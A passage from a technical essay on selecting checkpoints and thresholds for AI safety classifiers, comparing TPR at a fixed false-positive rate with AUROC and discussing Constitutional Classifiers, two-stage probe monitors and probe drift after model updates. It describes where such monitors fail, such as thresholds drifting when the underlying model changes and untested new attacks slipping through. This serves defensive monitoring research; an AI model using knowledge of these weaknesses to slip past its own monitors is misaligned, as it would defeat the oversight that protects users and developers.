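where SE(i) is the standard error of that paired difference, estimated with the paired bootstrap. Out of the leader and everything tied with it, the developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest AUROC.

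A margin stated in standard errors shrinks as the validation set grows, so with enough data the rule becomes selection by TPR. With a fixed margin of 2 points, the rule would still treat smaller real differences as ties, however much data there was.

Here are five invented checkpoints, scored on 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless items at 1% FPR:

| Checkpoint | Harmful items caught | TPR | AUROC | Gap to leader | Standard error of gap | Gap in standard errors |
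|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 128 | 64.0% | 0.953 | – | – | – |
| J | 127 | 63.5% | 0.957 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| K | 125 | 62.5% | 0.960 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.54 |
| L | 122 | 61.0% | 0.964 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.94 |
| M | 116 | 58.0% | 0.967 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.67 |

A margin of zero selects H. The choice changes to J at a quarter of a standard error, to K at a little over half, to L just below one, and to M, which has the highest AUROC, at 1.67. A developer who picked the margin after seeing this table could justify any of the five checkpoints, so the margin has to be chosen first.

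### What the margin does

With a margin of zero, the choice depends mostly on noise. H detects one more harmful item than J, which is far too little to show that H is better, yet the developer never compares their AUROCs. In the example with 20 equally good checkpoints, AUROC would not affect the choice five times out of six.

A wide margin, by contrast, makes the rule nearly the same as selecting by AUROC alone. Among those 20 checkpoints, about six of the other 19 fall within one standard error of the leader, and about 15 fall within two. With a margin of two standard errors, the rule therefore picks the highest AUROC from about 16 of the 20 checkpoints.

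How much this matters depends on whether the ROC curves cross. Checkpoint C has a higher TPR than A at every FPR, so AUROC also ranks C above A. Checkpoint B has a higher TPR than A at 1% FPR but a lower AUROC, so their curves cross. A is the wrong choice in both pairs, and the table shows how often the rule picks it if the checkpoints' errors are independent.

| Rule | Picks A over C | Picks A over B |
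|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR, margin of zero | 17% | 19% |
| Margin of half a standard error | 12% | 35% |
| Margin of one standard error | 11% | 55% |
| AUROC alone | 11% | over 99.9% |

A margin of half a standard error gets most of the benefit that AUROC can offer in choosing between A and C. A full standard error adds almost nothing there and makes the choice between A and B wrong more than half the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the pattern is the same, but the rule picks A over B less often (4%, 10% and 21% of the time at the three margins).

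Allowing for the TPR lost with each mistake, the half-error margin gives a higher TPR on average if pairs like A and C are more than about two and a half times as common as pairs like A and B. AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR ranked about one pair in six differently among the anomaly detectors described earlier, and one in four among the jailbreak detectors. Both figures favour using the margin, though not by much, and the ROC curves of checkpoints from one training run probably cross less often than those of different detectors.

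Combining the two measures adds little. In the earlier example of 20 checkpoints that really differ, picking by TPR at 1% FPR gained 2.6 points over a random choice, and picking by AUROC gained 2.7 if true AUROC and true TPR had a correlation of 0.85. At that correlation, the best possible weighted sum of the two measures would gain about 3.0, and no tie-break rule can beat it if everything is normally distributed. Both measures are computed on the same items, so they share some errors, which limits how much the second can add to the first. If the correlation is only 0.5, the best weighted sum gains 2.6 points, the same as TPR alone.

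### Other ways to break a tie

Measures other than AUROC can also break ties. A good tie-break closely tracks the true TPR at the target FPR, and its errors differ from those in the measured TPR. AUROC meets the second condition well, since most of the positive-negative pairs it compares have nothing to do with the threshold, but it can reflect differences in parts of the ROC curve far from the target FPR.

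Partial AUC is safer when curves cross. B has a higher partial AUC than A when the area is measured from zero to any limit below about 6% FPR. But partial AUC depends on the same few high-scoring harmless items that set the threshold, so a checkpoint whose TPR is high by chance will often have a partial AUC that is high by chance too. For small datasets, Škvára and colleagues recommend interpolating the ROC curve at the limit before computing the area.

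A simpler option is to average the TPR over several FPRs near the target. Averaged over 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, the true TPR is about 59% for A and 64% for B, so this measure ranks them correctly. The average changes in steps of an eighth of a point, which makes exact ties rarer. But it lowers A's standard error only from 5.8 points to about 5.0, because the four thresholds are close together and their errors are mostly shared. A developer who prefers this average could just as well rank by it from the start and skip the tie-break.

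Validation loss is the most convenient tie-break and probably the worst of these. The ordinary log loss isn't tied to any particular FPR. An experiment in steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, illustrates the problem, although it concerns the loss used for training and not for selection. Butora and Bas, in *MODE*, trained detectors with log loss, then gave them further training either with the same loss or with one of several losses aimed at low FPRs. On JPEG images of the highest quality setting, the results for log loss and for their own loss, aimed at 0.1% FPR, were:

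| Training loss | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 22.5% | 54.4% | 78.3% |
| MODE | 37.0% | 58.3% | 77.2% |

The two curves cross somewhere between 1% and 10% FPR. In all four image settings they tried, the log-loss detector had the lowest TPR at 1% FPR of the detectors compared. They warn that some results at very low FPRs are extremely noisy because the test set had 2,000 images without a message, so an FPR of 0.1% allows only two false positives.

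Their loss is log loss with its zero point moved to the threshold τ for the target FPR. If φ is the classifier's raw score, each harmful item adds log(1 + e^(τ − φ)) and each harmless item adds log(1 + e^(φ − τ)). The loss has two useful properties for a tie-break, since it varies smoothly and is centred on the right threshold, but it would still choose A over B at 1% FPR. On the raw scores, the harmful items' average loss is 0.72 for A and 0.76 for B, while the harmless items add the same amount to both. The penalty for a miss keeps growing as the item falls further below the threshold, so B gets large penalties for attacks that A would mostly have missed as well. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score and the threshold changes the loss without changing which items the classifier flags.

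### AUROC first, TPR second

A developer can also reverse the rule, treating checkpoints as tied when their AUROCs are close and then choosing the one with the highest TPR. This order needs a margin greater than zero. Exact ties in AUROC almost never happen, so without a margin TPR would hardly ever affect the choice.

With a margin of one standard error, putting AUROC first picks A over C about 12% of the time, roughly the same as putting TPR first. It picks A over B about 99% of the time. A's lead in AUROC over B is more than three standard errors, so the two rarely count as tied and TPR rarely corrects the choice. The order of the criteria therefore matters mainly when ROC curves cross, where putting AUROC first is much worse for an operator with a strict cap.

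Screening by AUROC first and then choosing by TPR still makes sense in some cases. If the target is 0.1% FPR and there are only 1,000 harmless items, measured TPR at that target is too noisy to be a good first criterion. AUROC can narrow the field, and TPR at 1% FPR, which is less noisy, can decide among the remaining checkpoints. This order also suits a first filter with a loose threshold, or a case where the FPR cap is undecided and could realistically be loose, because AUROC is then close to what the operator wants.

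A weaker version of the reverse order uses AUROC only as a floor. The developer throws out any checkpoint whose AUROC is far below the others', or below 0.5 on some family of attacks, and ranks the rest by TPR. This catches checkpoints whose training went wrong. The floor has to be low enough to keep B, which is the right choice even though its AUROC is 0.05 below A's.

### What contest organisers chose

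Contests rank entries by a stated measure, so they have to choose it publicly and in advance. Two series of contests on detection problems have published their measures. Each ranked entries by a single number, without the kind of tie-break described above.

In the ALASKA steganalysis contest of 2018–2019, entrants ordered 5,000 test images from most to least suspicious and did not have to submit a threshold. The organisers drew each entry's ROC curve from that order and ranked the entries by the share of hidden messages missed at a 5% false-alarm rate. The site also showed the lowest average error rate and the false-alarm rate at which half the messages are missed, but Yousfi, a member of the winning team, says in the slides *Modern Steganalysis* that these two scores didn't count. Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas (2019) explain in *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge* that they built the contest,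 including its ranking metric, around the constraints of forensic work. Butora and Bas note that false alarms in such work can lead to expensive investigations and to suspicion of the wrong person.

They also say that forensic work needs FPRs below 0.1%, far stricter than the contest's 5%. The size of the test set may help explain the difference. Yousfi's team estimated that about a tenth of the images contained a message, which leaves about 4,500 clean ones. At 0.1% FPR, each entry's threshold would have depended on only four or five of those.

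Even at 5%, the final ranking had a near-tie. During the contest, the live scores used a random 80% of the images, so that entrants couldn't tune their detectors to the test set. The final results, published by ALASKA (2019), used all of them:

| Final place | Missed at 5% false alarms, 80% of images | Missed at 5% false alarms, all images | Lowest average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.37% | 25.20% | 14.48% |
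| 2 | 50.00% | 51.60% | 25.20% |
| 3 | 54.93% | 53.8% | 26.33% |
| 4 | 53.35% | 54.2% | 25.78% |

The third and fourth entries swapped places when the last fifth of the images was included. Their final scores differed by 0.4 points, or about two images if 500 contained messages, while the standard error of each score is at least 2 points. The tie-break rule would have treated them as tied at almost any sensible margin, and breaking the tie by lowest average error rate would have put the fourth entry third. First place was clear throughout, with a lead of 26 points.

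For the second ALASKA contest, in 2020, the organisers switched to ranking entries by an area under the ROC curve weighted to emphasise detection at low false-alarm rates. The contest's own website, which accepted unofficial entries, ranked them by the share of positives missed at a 5% false-alarm rate. A weighted area uses more of the curve than a single point does, so it should produce fewer near-ties decided by a couple of images, but it also rewards some performance away from the target false-alarm rate.

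DCASE, an annual series of contests on recognising sounds, has a task on detecting faulty machines from recordings, and its organisers combine both kinds of measure. Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, use AUROC to assess overall detection and partial AUC up to 10% FPR to assess detection when false alarms are few. For each type of machine they compute two AUROCs, one for the usual recording conditions and one for changed conditions, plus one partial AUC. The official score is the harmonic mean of all these numbers over all the machines. (The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, so a single low value pulls it down sharply.)

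A combined score determines how large a gain in one measure must be to offset a loss in the other. In a harmonic mean, a small gain in a measure with value x raises the score in proportion to 1/x². If AUROC is 0.95 and partial AUC is 0.70, a gain of 0.01 in partial AUC raises the score as much as a gain of about 0.018 in AUROC. A tie-break, by contrast, never gives up more TPR than the margin allows, however large the difference in AUROC.

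The FPR limit matters as much as the formula. Under an equally weighted harmonic mean of AUROC and standardised partial AUC, checkpoint B beats checkpoint A by 0.84 to 0.82 with a limit of 1% FPR, but A beats B by 0.91 to 0.88 with DCASE's limit of 10%. DCASE could hardly have set a much lower limit, because its development data have only 100 normal test recordings per machine. The partial AUC up to 10% FPR depends on the ten highest-scoring of these recordings, and up to 1% it would depend on only one.

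The contest also evaluates the threshold separately. According to DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026), entrants submit both a score and a yes-or-no decision for every recording. The scores determine the ranking. The organisers use the decisions to calculate precision, TPR and F1, which they publish but don't use to rank entries. A good detector with a badly placed threshold can therefore still win. That is reasonable for a contest about detectors, but a deployed system also needs a well-placed threshold.

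### One criterion for the checkpoint, another for the threshold

A developer of a safety classifier can choose the checkpoint by one measure and the threshold by another. Subramanian and colleagues chose the epoch for their detector of unsafe conversations by its average precision at marking the turns and words responsible, and the threshold by TPR at no more than 5% FPR. On a test set in which half the conversations were unsafe, the detector caught 78.6% of the unsafe ones and had an AUROC of 0.940.

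The arrangement suits a model whose main purpose is to explain why a conversation went wrong, but it seems to have made the model somewhat worse at detecting unsafe conversations. Four variants, each with a component removed or a training step changed, all had higher average precision at detection than the full model. The best of them reached 97.5%, compared with 94.5% for the full model, but was much worse at finding the turns responsible. A developer who mainly wanted to flag unsafe conversations would have done better to choose a different model, and setting the threshold carefully afterwards wouldn't have made up for choosing this one.

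Using separate criteria to choose the epoch and set the threshold can also reduce bias in the threshold. Subramanian and colleagues used the same development data for both decisions, which would normally tend to make the threshold too low. But they chose the epoch for how well it marked passages, so its detection scores had little influence on the choice and this bias was less of a concern.

The threshold was still uncertain because they set it on few harmless conversations. They used one of their two sources, which had 106 harmless examples in the development data, so the 5% cap allowed at most five false positives. In the test set, the classifier flagged nine of 105 harmless conversations from that source. With so few conversations, chance alone could easily produce a rise from five to nine.

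## Classifiers in use: the false-positive rates chosen and the rates obtained

Anthropic has published two papers on its Constitutional Classifiers that give both the FPRs it aimed for and the refusal rates it measured on live traffic. The papers don't compare AUROC with TPR at a fixed FPR as ways of choosing checkpoints, but they show how far an operating point can shift between the data used to set it and live traffic. That shift affects how much weight to give a checkpoint's lead on a validation set.

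### Caps on several kinds of harmless data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used two classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests for help with chemical weapons. One scored the prompt, and the other scored the reply as the model wrote it, so the system could stop a reply partway through. The system refused if either score passed its threshold.

They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within these caps:

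| Harmless data | Cap on the system's FPR |
|---|---|
| WildChat, conversations of several turns | 0.5 points above the rate without classifiers |
| WildChat, single prompts | 5% |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts that sound harmful | 5 points above the rate without classifiers |

Two of the caps apply only to the refusals the classifiers add, because Claude refuses some harmless requests on its own. The OR-Bench cap works like a separate limit on hard negatives.

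This is the Neyman–Pearson rule with three caps instead of one. One checkpoint may reach the OR-Bench cap first and another the WildChat cap, so comparing them at the same FPR on either dataset would put one of them at a disadvantage. It is better to set each checkpoint's threshold as low as all the caps allow and then compare TPRs. The prompt and reply classifiers also share the caps, so each harmless conversation that one flags reduces the number the other can flag. A developer choosing a prompt classifier checkpoint should therefore reset both thresholds for every candidate.

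Sharma and colleagues also used TPR under fixed FPR limits to compare classifiers of different sizes and with different amounts of training data. Adding training examples on harmless topics, such as high-school chemistry, improved detection by over 40%, probably because the classifier learned to give harmless requests lower scores, which allowed lower thresholds. TPR at a fixed FPR reflects better scoring of harmless requests as well as better scoring of attacks.

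On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is 19 conversations, so from sampling error alone, the true increase could be about 0.2 to 0.6 points. An earlier prototype, with a design and thresholds chosen mainly to catch attacks, had refused about 44% of traffic.

### A target belongs to a dataset

With the same thresholds, the classifiers flagged harmless chemistry questions much more often. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They flagged 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, which is nearly seventy times the increase measured on live traffic. They also blocked 3.4% of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, not counting those the model itself refused.

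False-positive rates varied similarly for Google DeepMind's probes. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, with its threshold set to minimise weighted validation error, flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 1.2% of very long ones, but 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of multi-turn hard negatives.

The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues makes it possible to compare a target with live traffic directly. They set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and then reported how much production traffic each system refused:

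| System | Target on WildChat | Refused in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both fine-tuned language models | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with an activation probe | not stated | 0.050% |

The production figures include correct refusals, so the true FPRs are slightly lower. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the system refuses nearly all of those requests, correct refusals account for about 0.01 percentage points of each figure.

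The first two systems both had a target false-positive rate of 0.1% on WildChat, but neither refused exactly 0.1% of production traffic, and one refused nearly twice the share that the other did. An operator therefore can't predict production rates by multiplying every checkpoint's WildChat rate by the same factor. Some of the gap between the two systems may come from differences in their traffic, because they guarded different Claude models.

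Two candidate checkpoints with equal FPRs on WildChat may have different FPRs in use. The one with the lower live rate could lower its threshold and catch more attacks within the same live cap. Here, correcting for this difference would only increase the single classifier's advantage, since it also held up better when people tried to break it. They found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. Between closely matched checkpoints, the correction could change which one is better.

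Classifiers with the same overall false-positive rate can still differ in how often they wrongly flag particular groups of users. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their activation probe and a fine-tuned classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, and found that the probe flagged harmless science requests more often.

A target carries over much better when the harmless items come from the same source. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, tested this on a card-fraud detector. Berlin used 59,706 legitimate transactions to set thresholds and 139,315 others from the same dataset to check them:

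| Target FPR | Realised FPR |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.05% |
| 1% | 1.02% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 0.009% |

By Berlin's planning rule, measuring an FPR of p to within a fraction r of its value, with about 95% confidence, takes roughly 4/(r²p) harmless items. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value would take about 64,000. More items from WildChat would only make the measured rate on WildChat more precise, so an operator who can sample harmless live traffic should use it to set the thresholds at which candidates are compared.

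### Two stages, two operating points

In the two-stage systems, the first stage scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the second. The first stage's FPR can be far higher than any operator would accept for refusals, because a flag only triggers another check. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of their earlier two-stage system to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections, and the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. In the final system, the first-stage probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, or about one in every 110 exchanges that reached the second stage.

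The limit on the first stage's FPR comes mainly from computing cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost per exchange as

cost = cost of the first stage + f × cost of the second stage

where f is the share of harmless exchanges passed on. In the earlier system, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second stage on everything. A probe costs almost nothing because the guarded model has already computed the activations it reads. With a probe passing on 5.5%, the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

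The second stage can't recover an attack that the first stage lets through, so the system's TPR is never higher than the first stage's. A first-stage checkpoint should therefore have a high TPR at the rate of traffic it will pass on. The best checkpoint at that rate may not be the best at 0.1%, as with checkpoints A and B from the earlier sections:

| Use | FPR | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
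| As a first stage | 5.5% | 82% | 76% |
| Alone, refusing directly | 0.1% | 28% | 48% |

An operator who picked B for its TPR at a 0.1% false-positive rate and used it as a first stage would miss 24% of attacks instead of 18% before they reached the second stage.

The order in which A and B are combined can matter. Suppose their scores are unrelated, both among harmless items and among harmful ones, and the system is allowed to flag 0.1% of harmless items. If the first stage passes on 5.5% of harmless items, the second can flag 0.1/5.5, or 1.8%, of those. With A first, A passes on 82% of attacks and B flags 67% of those, so the system catches 55% of attacks. With B first it catches 50%, and B alone catches 48%.

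Real classifiers make some of the same mistakes, so the harmless items that reach the second stage will be harder for it than ordinary traffic. A developer should choose the second-stage checkpoint using harmless items that the first stage has sent to it. At a first-stage false-positive rate of 5.5%, a sample of 20,000 ordinary exchanges yields about 1,100 such items.

The checkpoint that performs best alone may also not be the best one to combine with another classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a fine-tuned classifier agreed less than the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with the fine-tuned classifier's caught more attacks than averaging the scores of the two fine-tuned classifiers. They chose the weights for these averages on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the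 average that included the probe, so the effect on that result is probably small.

A first stage is also easier to evaluate because more harmless items score above its threshold. Out of 1,000 harmless items, about 55 do at a false-positive rate of 5.5%, compared with about one at 0.1%. By the formula from the sampling section, the standard error of A's measured TPR is a little over 3 percentage points at 5.5% and about 10 at 0.1%. AUROC also picks A in this example, but a developer who knows how much traffic the first stage may pass on can measure TPR at the corresponding false-positive rate and has less need for AUROC.

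Kramár and colleagues tested a system that uses one probe with two thresholds. It lets an exchange through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was wide. Such a probe needs a high TPR at the loose lower threshold and very few false positives at the strict upper one. TPR at a single fixed FPR doesn't measure both, so it makes sense to choose the checkpoint by the performance of the whole system.

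According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier checks only whether the content is about a sensitive topic such as biology. Even a perfect topic classifier would send every harmless biology question to the second tier. If those questions count as false positives, the first tier's FPR depends mostly on how much harmless traffic is about biology, and is a poor measure of the checkpoint's quality.

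### An average over the low rates

In their 2025 study of low-compute monitors, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared classifiers by what they call log-space AUROC, which averages the TPR over FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They considered ordinary AUROC unreliable for performance at low FPRs, and TPR at a single FPR "too noisy". Their measure resembles the weighting by 1/FPR that Škvára and colleagues tried on anomaly detectors, but its lower limit doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

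The measure ranks checkpoint B above checkpoint A, as an operator with a strict cap would want. It is about 0.64 for B and 0.57 for A, because B is ahead over two thirds of the logarithmic range. With 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, A's value has a standard error of about 4.6 points, compared with 5.8 for TPR at 1% FPR. The improvement is modest because half the weight still comes from the ten highest-scoring harmless items.

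The same weighting would lead to the wrong choice for a first stage that sends 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, because A catches more attacks at that rate. Log-space AUROC suits a developer who wants to compare designs before deciding how to use each one, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did. Once the use is decided, a narrower range around its operating point is better.

They also found a case where validation loss was misleading. They retrained only the last layer or last few layers of a large model, which takes much less compute than training a separate classifier. These partly retrained models had significantly higher validation loss than fully trained models that did equally well on the test data. The validation examples resembled the synthetic training data, while the test set included unfamiliar kinds of attack. The authors suspect that the larger underlying model helped with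 those attacks. A developer who compared the two by validation loss would have wrongly rejected the partly retrained one. TPR or AUROC on the same synthetic examples might have been misleading too, since the classifiers differed mainly in how they handled unfamiliar data.

### When the model underneath changes

An activation probe reads the internal state of another model, so updating that model can change the probe's scores even if the probe itself is unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how such updates affect the operating point. They trained probes on publicly available models with up to nine billion parameters to detect harmful prompts, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced each model with a later version, keeping the probe and threshold fixed.

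The tests covered 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, making 18 cases. The FPR at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in the other seven. In the worst case, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

The two measures can diverge like this because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but more items, both harmful and harmless, score above the old threshold. For checkpoint A, adding 1 to every score raises the FPR from 1% to 9.2% and the TPR from 57% to 88%, while AUROC stays at 0.961. Raising the threshold by 1 restores both original rates.

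Real updates also change how spread out the scores are. In 63 further comparisons across several layers of each model, Shire and Kim tried to reproduce the new FPR by adjusting the old scores for harmless inputs. Shifting the scores to their new average came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 46 comparisons. Also rescaling them to match the new standard deviation raised that to 57.

The operator can restore the FPR without new labels, because the FPR depends only on harmless items and the harmless prompts that set the original threshold can be reused. The operator runs these stored prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold where the probe again flags 1% of them. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report this repair, 1,000 stored prompts brought the FPR, averaged over many random splits, back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Any single threshold set on 1,000 prompts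 is still as uncertain as described in the sampling section. The stored prompts must also come from the same population as the traffic whose FPR the operator wants to control.

Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, checking for a large fall in AUROC, or a low AUROC after the update, detected only 2% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts crossed the old threshold detected 94% of those cases and correctly cleared 89% of the other combinations.

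Berlin makes the same correction in every release, but for the whole range of scores. After each retraining, Berlin uses harmless items to fit a table that converts the new classifier's raw scores to a fixed scale, on which a threshold of 0.3 always gives an FPR of 1% and 0.5 gives 0.1%. Other software can then keep its rules when the classifier changes, such as blocking at an FPR of 0.1% and raising an alert at 1%. The conversion doesn't improve the ranking of items, so Berlin chooses between candidate models separately, by comparing their TPRs at a fixed FPR.

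### What a new threshold can't repair

Resetting the threshold restores the FPR but not necessarily the TPR. The results for the Mistral update, on two collections of prompts, show the difference:

| | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the update | 0.9170 | 0.9704 |
| AUROC after | 0.9112 | 0.9665 |
| TPR before, at 1% FPR | 39.6% | 71.3% |
| TPR after, old threshold | 79.1% | 89.4% |
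| TPR after, threshold reset to 1% FPR | 35.1% | 62.6% |

With the old threshold, the probe flags many more prompts of every kind, so it seems to detect far more attacks than before. When the threshold is reset to give the original FPR, TPR is 4.5 percentage points lower than before on one collection and 8.7 points lower on the other. More harmful prompts now score below the top 1% of harmless ones, and no threshold can catch them while keeping the FPR within the 1% cap. AUROC fell by only 0.006 and 0.004, too little to suggest such a large drop in TPR. In the other seven cases, TPR after the reset stayed close to its old level or rose.

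An operating point can therefore get worse in two ways. In threshold drift, the scores shift but harmful items near the threshold still score above harmless ones, so the operator can fix the problem by resetting the threshold after choosing the checkpoint. In a loss of ranking at low FPR, harmless items near the threshold come to score above harmful ones, and the operator has to change the classifier or accept the lower TPR.

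A developer can change a classifier without starting again. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning a model often leaves its old probes misaligned with the signal they were trained to read, although the signal itself usually survives. Duan could sometimes correct this without labels by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, and recommends retraining the probes that this doesn't fix. Either repair changes how the probe ranks items, so the developer has to evaluate the repaired probe as a new checkpoint.

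If the operator will reset the threshold before using the classifier, only worse ranking should count against a checkpoint. Suppose two candidates' thresholds were both set for a 1% FPR, but on new data the first has an FPR of 3% and the second 1%. It would be a mistake to reject the first for its higher FPR, or to prefer it for any extra attacks it caught at 3%. The developer should reset both thresholds on harmless items from the new data and compare the TPRs again. TPR at the same fixed FPR is a better test of lasting quality than the results at the old thresholds, and it is more sensitive than AUROC when the ranking changes only near the top.

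Drift does matter if the operator can't reset the threshold in time, for instance because another company runs the underlying model and updates it without notice. A candidate with more stable scores is then worth choosing even if its TPR is somewhat lower. Developers could estimate this stability by training the candidates on an old version of the model and testing them on the next. Shire and Kim selected layers and training settings by AUROC and didn't repeat the selection by TPR at a fixed FPR, so their results don't show which criterion finds more durable probes.

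A new kind of attack can also lower the TPR without changing the scores of harmless items. Resetting the threshold on harmless items won't correct this. The developer needs examples of the new attack to see which candidate checkpoints rank it high enough.

### The checkpoints that nobody reports

The published reports describe in much more detail the classifiers that developers kept than the ones they rejected. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security. They say that better training settings helped their improved classifiers, but don't list the settings they tried. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they compare designs, such as different model sizes or numbers of layers for a probe, but don't give the AUROC and TPR of the individual checkpoints they passed over. Readers therefore can't tell whether choosing by AUROC would have led to a different classifier, or whether that classifier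 would have done better in use.

Kramár and colleagues come closest with their results for the median, chosen and best of 100 seeds, but they selected by only one criterion. The live results are even more limited, because a developer normally has a production refusal rate only for a system it has run on production traffic. Even for those systems, the production TPR is unknown, because nobody labels all the attacks that got through. Developers instead use results from hired attackers, who may not resemble the people who misuse the service.

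Developers could fill some of this gap, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, by publishing each finalist's AUROC, its TPR at the target FPR, and the share of live traffic it flags at that threshold. They can measure the last figure without refusing any requests. Throughout December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow mode, in which a classifier scores live traffic but its flags have no effect on users. Running the checkpoint with the highest AUROC alongside the one with the highest TPR would show whether their live FPRs differ, and reviewers could read the exchanges that only one of them flagged.
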